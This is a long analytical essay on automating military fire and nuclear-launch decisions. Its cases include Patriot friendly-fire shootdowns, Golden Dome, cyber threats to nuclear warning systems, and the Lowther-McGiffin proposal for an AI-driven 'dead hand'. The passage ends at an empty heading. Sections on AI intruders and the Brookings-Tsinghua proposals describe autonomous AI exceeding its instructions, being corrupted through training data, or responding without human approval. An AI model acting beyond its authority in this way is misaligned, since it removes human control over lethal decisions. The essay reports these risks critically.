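The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft on poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence units, and a "largely automatic" operating method. Crews had learned to trust software meant for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days they faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, and the board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations would cause about two shootdowns in two million.

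Training had made it harder for crews to catch such mistakes. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track everything else in the air. General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubted that anyone could, and thought that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if it is officially classed as something else.

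After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This restored a human decision at a higher level of command, but a request to the Air Force could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. One Iraqi type could reach its target in as little as three to four minutes, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, but there also happened to be no more Iraqi missiles to shoot at.

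Over the following years the Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Army didn't lengthen training much, and similar errors still appeared in tests when events didn't follow the script. In 2016 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was evaluating a software upgrade meant partly to improve the identification of aircraft. Misidentification has continued despite all these changes. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely.

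### Why commanders accepted automatic fire

Governments have mostly accepted automatic fire from defensive weapons that shoot only at a narrow class of targets, cover a limited area, are switched on for a short time, and can be stopped by a person. The American directive on autonomous weapons exempts systems of roughly this kind from its special approval process. The table compares two such systems with launch on warning.

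| Condition | Phalanx on a warship | Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Nuclear launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive use | Yes | Yes | No, the warheads land in another country |
| Narrow target class | Fast objects closing on the ship | Missiles, but the software also took an aircraft for one | Incoming missiles trigger it, but the response hits silos, bases and possibly cities |
| Limited area | About 1.5 km | Large areas full of friendly aircraft | No |
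| Short activation | Usually, when the crew expects an attack | No, for much of a 30-day campaign | No, the forces are always on alert |
| Veto | Yes, for a few seconds | Yes, even after firing | None after launch |

Phalanx meets all five conditions, and its known errors have been small. In February 1991 the Phalanx gun on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar. Four rounds hit the Missouri and nobody was hurt. In 2003 Patriot met the conditions less well than its operators assumed. The Soviet Perimeter system met the conditions of short activation and a human veto.

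In air defence, the time available is a good predictor of whether crews keep manual approval. They keep it for aircraft, which approach over several minutes, and give it up for missiles. But time doesn't explain why nuclear launch is different. A submarine missile can leave an American president no time to think, and Soviet leaders facing the Pershing II had no more. If lack of time were a sufficient reason, both governments would have automated the decision to launch.

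The cost of a mistake explains more. Suppose *F* is the harm done by firing when there is no attack, *M* the harm done by holding fire when there is one, and *p* the probability that the attack is real. Firing does less harm on average when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The MIT slides estimate that missing an Iraqi missile could kill up to thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, a crew should fire when the chance of a real missile is above about 1 percent. For launch on warning, firing by mistake is the worse error because it would start a nuclear war, while waiting during a real attack would lose the silo missiles but leave the submarines. If a mistaken launch is 100 times worse than waiting during a real attack, the president needs to be 99 percent sure the attack is real before launching.

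Someone who thinks losing the silos would mean losing the war will set *M* much higher and accept less certainty. Whatever the value of *M*, nobody can measure how reliable nuclear warning is against a real attack, because there has never been one. Air-defence crews can learn from real engagements, and engineers can test their systems against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, as DOT&E recommended for Patriot.

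The five conditions are best understood as ways of keeping *F* small. Time pressure creates the demand for automatic fire, and whether a government allows it depends largely on how much harm an error would do. It also matters whether the commander can wait, as a president with submarines at sea can and a captain with a missile 20 seconds away cannot.

### Drones

Most attack drones are slow enough for a person to approve each shot, unless many arrive at once. A long-range drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover the last 10 km. An operator who needs ten seconds per target can approve at most 20 shots in that time, so if 60 drones arrive together, the operator won't get to 40 of them.

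Commanders can add operators, or let one person approve fire against everything in a sector for several minutes. The second option formally keeps a human in the loop, but that person approves an area and a period instead of checking each target. This is reasonable over open sea or an empty front line. Near an airport or over a city, police drones, air ambulances and hobbyists share the sky, and a mistake is more likely to kill bystanders. The wording of the 2026 purchasing rules for counter-drone systems therefore matters as much as the speed of the drones.

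### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome and run by General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (2025) describes a plan with three layers of interceptors on land and one in space. The space layer would attack missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning and before they can release decoys. *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a talk to the American Physical Society, explains that this requires orbiting weapons because interceptors based on land, at sea or in the air could not reach the missiles in time from safe locations.

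The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, according to The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome billion dollar gamble*. By Blair's timetable, the chance to intercept would usually have passed before the president joined the warning call, so someone of lower rank, or a machine, would have to decide.

Human approval would also require more interceptors. Suppose detecting and tracking a missile takes the first minute of a three-minute boost phase, leaving an interceptor two minutes to reach it. A 30-second decision cuts that flying time by a quarter. The area an interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of its flying time, so it shrinks to about 56 percent of its original size, and the system needs nearly 80 percent more interceptors in orbit. With a five-minute boost phase, the increase is about 30 percent. These figures ignore the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, which would make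 both increases larger.

In August 2026 Guetlein said that operators would be able to choose a level of automation "from none to fully automated", as Defense Daily reported, and that they would need more as a fight sped up. In September he said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop". Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but expect a large attack to leave no time for a human to decide on each shot.

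The space layer may never be built. Guetlein has said he will not build it unless it is affordable and can be produced in quantity, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. Twelve companies had passed the first of four tests by August 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* (2026) reports that flight tests of prototypes should begin in 2027.

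If it is built, it will meet fewer of the five conditions than Phalanx does. It would be defensive, and operators could switch the automatic mode on for short periods. But the interceptors would pass over most of the world, and a civilian space rocket produces a bright plume as it climbs, as a missile does. Destroying such a rocket over Russia or China by mistake could look like the first shot of a war. Under Guetlein's scheme, the system would be most automatic in a crisis, when the other side would be most likely to see such an error as an attack.

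Golden Dome could also affect decisions about launching nuclear weapons. One aim of Trump's order, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, is for the United States to "guarantee its secure second-strike capability". If interceptors stopped half of the 800 warheads in the earlier silo example, about 144 of the 400 silos would survive instead of 16, and the president would lose less by waiting. Stopping half is a generous assumption, since, according to Scientific American, even a space layer with thousands of interceptors would not be built to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. Leaders in Moscow or Beijing who believed the defence would work might also decide to fire earlier, before an American attack left them with too few missiles to get through.

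## From 2010: cyberattack on warning systems as an argument for and against automation

The decision to fire on a warning depends on how likely the attack is to be real, and officers judge that largely from what their screens show. An intruder in the computers that feed those screens could change their judgement. The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, and inconsistencies in the data revealed that they were false. An intruder could choose when a false attack appeared and make the data plausible.

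### What an intruder could do

An intruder could interfere in four broad ways. The first is to blind the sensors, either by stopping their data or by altering it to hide a real launch. The second is to forge an attack by feeding false missiles into the warning network. The third is to cut the command links, which would keep leaders from conferring or crews from receiving an order. The fourth is to corrupt planning data, such as the target locations stored in each missile's guidance computer. This might go unnoticed until a president chose an option that did not work as described in the briefing.

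Blinding sensors and cutting communication links would help a state that was about to strike. Faking an attack makes less sense for a nuclear state, because it would invite retaliation against itself. A fake attack is more likely to come from a third party that wants two other states to fight, or from an intruder whose tampering has an unintended effect.

An intruder would find it much harder to launch another country's missile than to affect what its officers believe or whether their orders arrive. In *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, Borja (2020) examined the American silo missiles from public sources and found no set of weaknesses that would let an outsider retarget and launch one. The crews do not hold all the codes they need, and the president's own code reportedly exists only in physical form.

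Many military networks have no connection to the internet, but attackers can still get in. In 2008 a worm got into secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably on a USB drive that an authorised user had plugged in, and the Pentagon banned such drives for more than a year. Attackers can also tamper with hardware. From the late 1970s Soviet agents rigged 16 typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad to transmit every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off, according to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013).

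### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010 the five launch control centres of a missile squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the land-based force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem, then put all 50 missiles under one centre.

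Officials found no sign of tampering. The centres take turns querying the missiles about their condition. A badly seated circuit card in one centre's computer had put the queries out of step, so messages collided. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

Thomas said that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch and that the missiles' wartime capability was unaffected. Borja takes the episode more seriously. The missiles also accept launch orders by radio from an airborne command post, and the ground centres normally send a continuous signal that blocks such orders. The outage stopped this signal, so the centres could not have blocked a launch command from someone imitating the aircraft. This does not contradict Thomas, since an impostor would still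 have had to reproduce a valid command, but the outage removed one layer of protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

The Air Force had seen a similar fault in 1998, when investigators traced lost communications to another loose card in the same type of computer. They recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards, but the Air Force never adopted some of them. Its report on the 2010 outage acknowledged that those changes might have prevented or shortened it. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software, equipment to detect such jams, and hardware to hold the cards in place.

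For those 45 minutes, the crews could not have told from their consoles whether a loose card or an enemy had caused the fault. A missile launched from Russia when the fault began would have landed 15 minutes before they isolated it.

### What official audits found

The Defense Science Board, which had earlier reported on the Patriot shootdowns, spent 18 months studying the cyber threat. It sorted attackers into six tiers. The lowest use known weaknesses, while the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating new ones. The board put only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, in the top tiers.

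It found that ordinary military systems were poorly protected against cyberattack. Pentagon "red teams", which play the enemy in exercises, often did so much damage with tools anyone could download that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. The nuclear forces were regularly tested for reliability and readiness, but nobody had tested most of their systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for the silo missiles.

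The board nevertheless expected deterrence to hold for the foreseeable future because only a few states had the necessary skills, those states had much to lose, and the United States was confident it could identify whoever mounted a catastrophic attack. Nobody had a measure that could predict how well a system would withstand intrusion, and the board pointed out that testing can reveal weaknesses but never prove a system secure.

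Later reviews added detail:

- In 2017 the board asked for an immediate programme to certify nuclear forces and NC3 against cyberattack, with an annual assessment. It also advised against making new nuclear weapons "networked by default", Federal News Network reported.
- In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools while remaining largely undetected. Its authors confirmed that the study included nuclear systems but did not name them.
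- Test results from 2015 on new terminals for sending war plans by satellite showed that some nuclear emergency messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted. The cause was faulty equipment, not an intruder.
- Documents from 2016 on the infrared warning satellites showed that testers had never completed a search for weaknesses or a trial break-in.
- In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of how well the department was reducing cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

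These weaknesses were found in tests, and the military may have fixed many of them. They do not show that a foreign government has broken into American nuclear command. Most of the detailed results are secret, including those of "Red Domino", an inquiry President Obama ordered in 2010 into the silo missiles.

For years, officers argued that old equipment protected the force because nobody could hack a computer that ran on eight-inch floppy disks. Borja replies that criminals distributed the first ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment, on floppy disks in 1989. Old machines are still harder to attack, because their disks hold little and do not run programs automatically, but the United States is replacing them. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that warhead officials told GAO that current weapons contain little vulnerable computing but that those entering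 the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. Sentinel, the new silo missile, depends heavily on software, and GAO found in 2026 that the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software's design. The delay leaves time to build in security from the start, which costs less than adding it later.

### The case for automating

If hostile software spreads between machines in seconds, an operator who reads an alert and telephones a superior will be too late, and only other software can isolate the affected machine in time. Warning crews have less than five minutes to judge an event, which is too little time to investigate whether someone has tampered with the data, but software can check for tampering continuously, before any alarm occurs.

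Software can also compare more sources than a crew can. American infrared satellites detect about 8,000 events a year, and ground controllers attribute only about 200 of them to missile launches. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes further uses, such as comparing a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or spotting odd readings from a failing sensor. Either could have helped Petrov in 1983. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes predicting maintenance needs as a valuable use, and such software might catch a fault like a loose circuit card.

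The boldest argument favours automating retaliation itself to deter a decapitation strike. An attacker who cuts the links between leaders and their forces hopes to escape retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker expects retaliation with a probability of 95 percent if the links survive and 40 percent if an intruder has cut them. The intrusion then lowers the chance of retaliation by 55 percentage points. If a machine would still retaliate 90 percent of the time after the links were cut, the intrusion lowers the chance by only 5 points. The Soviet Perimeter system, which War on the Rocks calls a failsafe against a decapitation strike, followed this reasoning.

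Few American analysts go that far. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. It wants systems that combine machine speed with human judgement and avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### What two alarms are worth

Cross-checking sources helps only if an intruder cannot corrupt them together. A small calculation shows how much this matters, using illustrative figures because nobody knows the real ones.

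Suppose that on a given occasion, before any alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. A sensor always detects a real attack, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

Chance of attack = prior ÷ (prior + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

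After one alarm, the probability that an attack is real is 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or about 9 percent. In ten million such occasions there would be 1,000 real attacks and about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be real.

If a second sensor is added whose faults are independent of the first's, both give a false alarm together only once in a million occasions. That makes about ten double false alarms in ten million occasions, compared with the same 1,000 attacks. Two alarms therefore imply a 99 percent chance of attack, which is the reasoning behind two-sensor confirmation.

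An intruder who can trigger both sensors at once removes the benefit of having two. If that happens as often as a single sensor gives a false alarm, two alarms again imply about 9 percent. The table shows the cases in between.

| Chance that an intruder triggers both sensors when there is no attack | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
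| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

If an intrusion triggers false alarms on every sensor at once in just one of 10,000 occasions, a tenth as often as one sensor's ordinary false alarm, near-certainty that an attack is real falls to even odds. Adding a third or fourth sensor to the same compromised network would not improve those odds.

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, officers might put that chance at 1 in 100 before any alarm. If an intruder can forge a double alarm as often as 1 time in 1,000, a double alarm would then raise the probability to about 91 percent. Officers are therefore more likely to believe a forged alarm if the intruder waits for a crisis.

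American warning satellites and radars detect missiles by different physical means, but their data may still pass through the same computers. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in such shared computers, and software that merges every source into one assessment could recreate that weakness on a larger scale. Such software helps most if operators can still see each sensor's readings over links that bypass it.

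A person can act as an additional sensor only if they know something the intruder could not alter, so an officer who sees only the merged verdict adds nothing. Suppose an officer with outside information accepts 90 percent of real warnings and 10 percent of forged ones. If a warning has a 9 percent chance of being real, the officer's acceptance raises that chance to about 47 percent, and rejection lowers it to about 1 percent.

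### The case against automating

Every automated step adds code and data that an intruder can attack. Someone can corrupt a system trained on past launches by tampering with its software, incoming data or training examples. According to War on the Rocks, AI in nuclear command can also produce false outputs, and people often cannot trace how it reached a conclusion. Tampering is hard to detect if nobody knows why a system normally reports what it does.

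In an automatic system, an error also leads directly to action. Borja gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. In December 1999 its landing software mistook a spurious signal during descent for a landing and shut off the engines. The software had worked as its designers specified. An automatic response that treats silence as evidence can fail in the same way. One of Perimeter's four launch conditions was a dead link to the General Staff, so an intruder who cut that link, perhaps only to spy on it or to test access, would have met that condition.

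People can use information from outside the warning network, such as whether there is a crisis, whether the supposed attacker's leaders are at home, and whether the attack makes military sense. The last of these was one of Petrov's reasons for doubt. Agahi argues that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

This advantage has limits, because a careful forger would study what officers look for and supply it. The Defense Science Board reported that adversaries had stolen huge amounts of weapon design information, including which processes were automated and which were controlled by people. Too many alerts can also overwhelm officers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms reductions, asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts,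 each requiring acknowledgment. His doubts helped because he had only a few signals and some time to consider them.

The cases for and against automation mostly concern different steps. Software that tests sensors for faults or tampering leaves every decision point in place, and the objections to it are about how well people can check it. Only the decapitation argument calls for removing the person who decides. But submarines at sea also reduce what an attacker gains from decapitation, and their crews can wait while someone restores contact. The argument for an automatic response is stronger for a state whose retaliation depends on missiles at known locations and a few leaders in one city.

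Borja's own remedy is to end launch on warning, a policy that leaves only minutes to tell whether an alert comes from a cyberattack, a sensor fault or a real missile attack. De-alerting would also help against intruders because they could not remove safety pins or turn switches in the silos remotely, though crews would need minutes to hours to do it by hand.

### When spying looks like preparation

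Access gained to spy on a computer network can later be used to attack it, so a government that finds foreign software in its warning system can rarely be sure whether the intruder meant to read the data or corrupt it. According to the Defense Science Board, investigators often discover that successful intrusions had gone unnoticed for a year or more.

If the discovery comes during a crisis, leaders may conclude that an attack is imminent and that they will soon lose the ability to give orders. They then have the same incentive to fire early that decapitation weapons created in the 1980s, even though nobody has launched anything. A spying operation ordered years earlier by an official who has since retired could cause this.

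Such mistakes are more likely when nuclear and conventional operations use the same satellites, links or command posts, which is known as entanglement. An enemy who attacks a satellite to hinder a conventional campaign may also be attacking the means of ordering a nuclear response, and the victim cannot easily tell which effect the enemy wanted. The satellite terminals that garbled test messages in 2015 handle both nuclear and non-nuclear war plans. Shabbir (2026) notes in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk* that space systems for nuclear command were originally separate and highly classified.

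The board proposed partly separating conventional from nuclear forces. The Pentagon would give a small conventional force, perhaps 20 aircraft out of hundreds, the strongest cyber protection, so that a president could respond to a crippling cyberattack without nuclear weapons. Unlike the B-52 bomber, these aircraft would not have both nuclear and conventional missions. The board proposed this mainly because protecting everything to the highest standard was unaffordable. Separation would also make an attack on a conventional unit less likely to look like an attack on the nuclear force. But it requires buying duplicate equipment and shows an enemy exactly which systems are nuclear.

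### Automated defence and AI intruders

Like the Phalanx gun on a warship, automatic cyber defence inside a state's own networks is defensive, works in a limited area, and usually does reversible harm when it makes a mistake. In nuclear command, a mistake could do more harm. A program that wrongly isolates a suspicious machine might cut off a radar during an alarm or block the message that would have resolved the alarm, and this would look much like an attack to the crews. Engineers can reduce the danger by letting the program block traffic while requiring a person's approval before it disconnects a sensor or a launch centre.

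Automatic action outside a state's own networks is more dangerous. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that one country's defensive AI might automatically respond to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Both could retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

There is some evidence that AI is making intrusion easier to attempt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, draws on a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic about state and non-state actors who had tried to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities. Records of such attempts are weaker evidence than a test of what AI can do, and trying to use AI for hacking is a long way from breaking into an isolated military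 network. The trend would still matter if it continued, because the Defense Science Board's confidence in 2013 rested partly on how few attackers had top-tier skills, and those few had much to lose. If AI gave such skills to more groups, the third-party forger would become more plausible and the attacker harder to identify.

### The American and Chinese proposals of September 2026

In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, published proposals on these dangers in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times published Reuters' summary of the proposals as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

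Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure, because an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that participants in the dialogue had already found it necessary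 to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries.

Sisson's rule would restore a human decision point where software might otherwise act alone. It would not stop a person from ordering the attack, and an attack approved by a general would look the same to the victim as one started by a program. Neither government could easily verify that the other was complying. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command would address more of the danger, but intelligence agencies would resist it because the access that makes interference possible also lets them watch for launch preparations.

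The hotline is meant to let one government tell the other, after something has gone wrong, that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing crisis line works. Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That delay would make a hotline useless during a missile warning, but it could still help if a government discovered an intrusion early and was willing to ask about it before retaliating. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

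### Fail-safe reviews

A state can also look for weaknesses in its own systems through a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems. The aim is to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews and to take AI into account in them.

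Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews may have made: that a system behaves largely as its designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before they use it. She thinks it is not enough to ask whether a human is in the loop, because AI may already have shaped the intelligence, the warning and the options that reach that person. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, the human in the loop has historically been expected to "verify and analyze the information" from nuclear command systems and handle technical problems, as well as decide on a launch. A review could test this verification by feeding a forged attack into an exercise and seeing whether the crew has any independent way to detect the forgery.

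The weaknesses of reviews are that a government examines its own systems, keeps the results secret and may ignore the advice, as the Air Force did with some of the 1998 recommendations. But reviews don't require an agreement with an adversary, and they take place when there is time to think.

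## From 2018: hypersonic missiles and the renewed case for automatic response

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Avangard, a hypersonic weapon, meaning one that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. A large ballistic missile carries it to the edge of space, and it then glides to its target through the upper atmosphere. Russia put the first ones into service at the end of 2019. Hypersonic weapons revived the old argument that a machine will have to respond if people can't decide quickly enough.

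The best-known version of this argument appeared in a 2019 article on the website of Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two Americans who teach nuclear strategy, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening decision time so much that the United States might need an automated response based on AI. Their argument depends first on how many minutes these weapons actually take away.

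### Whether gliders arrive sooner

An ordinary ballistic missile is already very fast. Its warhead coasts through space at about 7 km per second, while a glider starts its glide at up to about 6 or 7 km per second and then loses speed to the air. The rate at which it slows is roughly:

Deceleration = (*g* − *v*²/*r*) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio)

Here *g* is the strength of gravity, *v* the glider's speed and *r* its distance from the centre of the Earth. The *v*²/*r* term appears because the ground curves away beneath a fast object, so it needs less lift to stay up. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.5, a plausible guess for this kind of vehicle, a glider that starts at 6 km per second slows to 3 km per second in 20 minutes and covers about 5,600 km. A ballistic warhead on the lowest-energy path would cover the same distance in 22 minutes. Over 10,000 km, both take a little over half an hour. These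 times exclude the few minutes when the rocket engines burn.

Hypersonic cruise missiles, whose engines run all the way to the target, are slower than gliders. Lowther and McGiffin quote Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who said there may be six minutes between launch and impact. At Mach 5, about 1.5 km per second at the height where such missiles fly, a missile covers only 540 km in six minutes. An ordinary ballistic missile fired from that distance would land in about five and a half minutes, so the warning is short because the launcher is close, as it was with the Pershing II.

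### What the radars lose

The larger difference is in when a radar can see the weapon. A glider spends most of its flight at a height of around 40 km, whereas a long-range warhead climbs to 1,000 km or more. The curve of the Earth hides anything beyond this distance, measured along the ground:

Distance = *R* × arccos(*R* ÷ (*R* + *h*))

*R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, *h* is the height of the object, and the angle is in radians. The table applies the formula to a radar next to the target, except in the last row, which uses the formula for ships' radars with an antenna 20 metres up.

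| Weapon | Height | Speed | Distance at which the radar can first see it | Time left | Can infrared satellites see the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,000 km | 6 km/s | 3,400 km | About 9 minutes | Yes |
| Glider | 40 km | 3 km/s | 700 km | About 4 minutes | Yes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 30 km | 1.5 km/s | 600 km | About 7 minutes | Probably, while its booster burns |
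| Subsonic cruise missile | 50 metres | 0.25 km/s | 50 km | About 3 minutes | Usually not |

Real radars give a little less warning, because they can't search right down to the horizon. If the lowest usable beam points 3 degrees above it, the ballistic warhead comes into view about 3,000 km away and the glider about 450 km away. That leaves eight and a half minutes for the warhead and two and a half for the glider, so the gap below the beam helps the glider more.

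A president doesn't lose all of this time. A glider needs the same kind of rocket as a warhead, so infrared satellites would detect its launch just as early. A glider launched from Russia wouldn't change the first ten minutes of Blair's timetable, when the only evidence comes from satellites.

In Blair's timeline, radars confirm the attack between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, while the president is deliberating. But the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England might never detect a glider that passed more than 700 km from each of them. A radar near the target would detect it only at about the twenty-sixth minute of a 30-minute flight, well after the order to launch would have to go out. The president would have the same number of minutes but only one kind of sensor to rely on. In the earlier invented example, the chance that the attack was real was 9 percent when only one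 kind of sensor reported it, compared with 99 percent when both kinds did.

Satellites may be able to recover part of this. A glider's skin heats to more than 1,000 degrees, and in February 2024 the United States launched two prototype satellites designed to track that heat. They would show the crews where the glider was going, and a second look would help rule out false alarms from sunlight on clouds. But they are still infrared sensors, so they would not provide the physically different evidence that the two-sensor rule requires.

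### Knowing where the weapon is going

Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines its path, so a computer can predict where it will land. In 1960, the lack of predicted impact points helped show that the Thule alarm was false. A hypersonic glider can turn, which makes such predictions much less useful.

A glider can't turn sharply, however. At 3 km per second and banked at 45 degrees, it flies a curve with a radius of about 1,100 km. It could move its impact point by roughly 200 km to either side over its last four minutes, and by about 15 km over the last minute. Lowther and McGiffin write that gliders can hide their target until the last few seconds. That may be true of which building a glider will hit, which matters a great deal to someone trying to shoot it down. A president needs to know whether the target is Washington, a missile field or a base in another country.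 That would usually be fairly clear some minutes before impact, but the president may already have had to choose by then.

The number of gliders an enemy has also matters. Analysts estimate that Russia has about a dozen Avangards, far too few to attack 400 silos. These gliders could hit a few command posts or radars ahead of a larger ballistic missile attack, which the warning system would detect as usual.

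The slowest weapon in the table can give the least warning. A subsonic cruise missile may fly for hours, but an infrared satellite will usually miss its launch, and ground radars may not detect it until it is about three minutes away. Lowther and McGiffin recognise this problem, saying that stealthy cruise missiles "are here" while hypersonic cruise missiles are still in development. A surprise attack on Washington with a handful of stealthy cruise missiles might leave the president no time to decide, and faster software would help little if no sensor had detected them.

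### South Asia

India and Pakistan have faced flight times this short for decades. Islamabad and Delhi are under 700 km apart, and an ordinary ballistic missile crosses that distance in six or seven minutes. At that point in Blair's timetable, American officers would still be getting people onto the conference call. A glider might shorten the flight by a minute or two.

Neither country is known to have an automatic launch system. Analysts believe that both keep most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so they can't fire on a few minutes' warning and have to plan on riding out an attack. This is becoming less true of India, which is putting some missiles in sealed canisters that may already hold warheads.

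An accident in March 2022 tested the arrangement. India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile, which came down deep inside Pakistan about seven minutes later. Pakistan didn't fire back. One missile in a calm period is a weak test, since the same flight during a war might have looked like the start of an attack. But Pakistan's leaders didn't have to decide whether it was an attack before the missile landed, because nothing they needed for retaliation was about to be destroyed.

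### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin start from deterrence. In their account, an enemy refrains from attacking because it expects the United States to detect a launch, choose a response and send the order. If new weapons leave too little time for all three, the enemy may stop expecting this. They consider three remedies before their own:

- The United States could rebuild its forces to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting its new land-based missiles on roads and railways. They object that many Americans would die before any response, that the country's leaders might be among them, and that this would mean tearing up a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.
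- It could improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first. They call this "antithetical to American values", though possibly better than the destruction of American society.
- It could put missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders also had only minutes, in the hope of frightening them into an arms-control treaty. They think this is how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about. If one nuclear power refused to join, though, a race for the ability to strike first would follow.

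Their fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin distinguish their proposal from the Soviet Perimeter system, which they regard as an automated "dead man" switch, because their system would choose the response according to its own assessment of the attack. This difference makes their proposal more dangerous. Their outline includes none of Perimeter's four launch conditions, so their system could fire before anything had exploded and while the president was alive and reachable. It would remove human decision points in two of the four ways, because the president's choice would be settled in advance and a machine would judge whether an attack was real.

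They hedged the idea heavily. A program can master Go by playing itself repeatedly, but they noted that nobody can practise nuclear war that way, so they thought a narrow system that matches an attack to a planned option would be easier to build than one that learns. They wrote that AI might reduce the time problem "to a small degree" and that its failures are numerous. Their main concern was to get both sides of the American nuclear debate to take shrinking decision time seriously, whichever remedy the country chose. They returned to the proposal in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*.

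### Replies to the proposal

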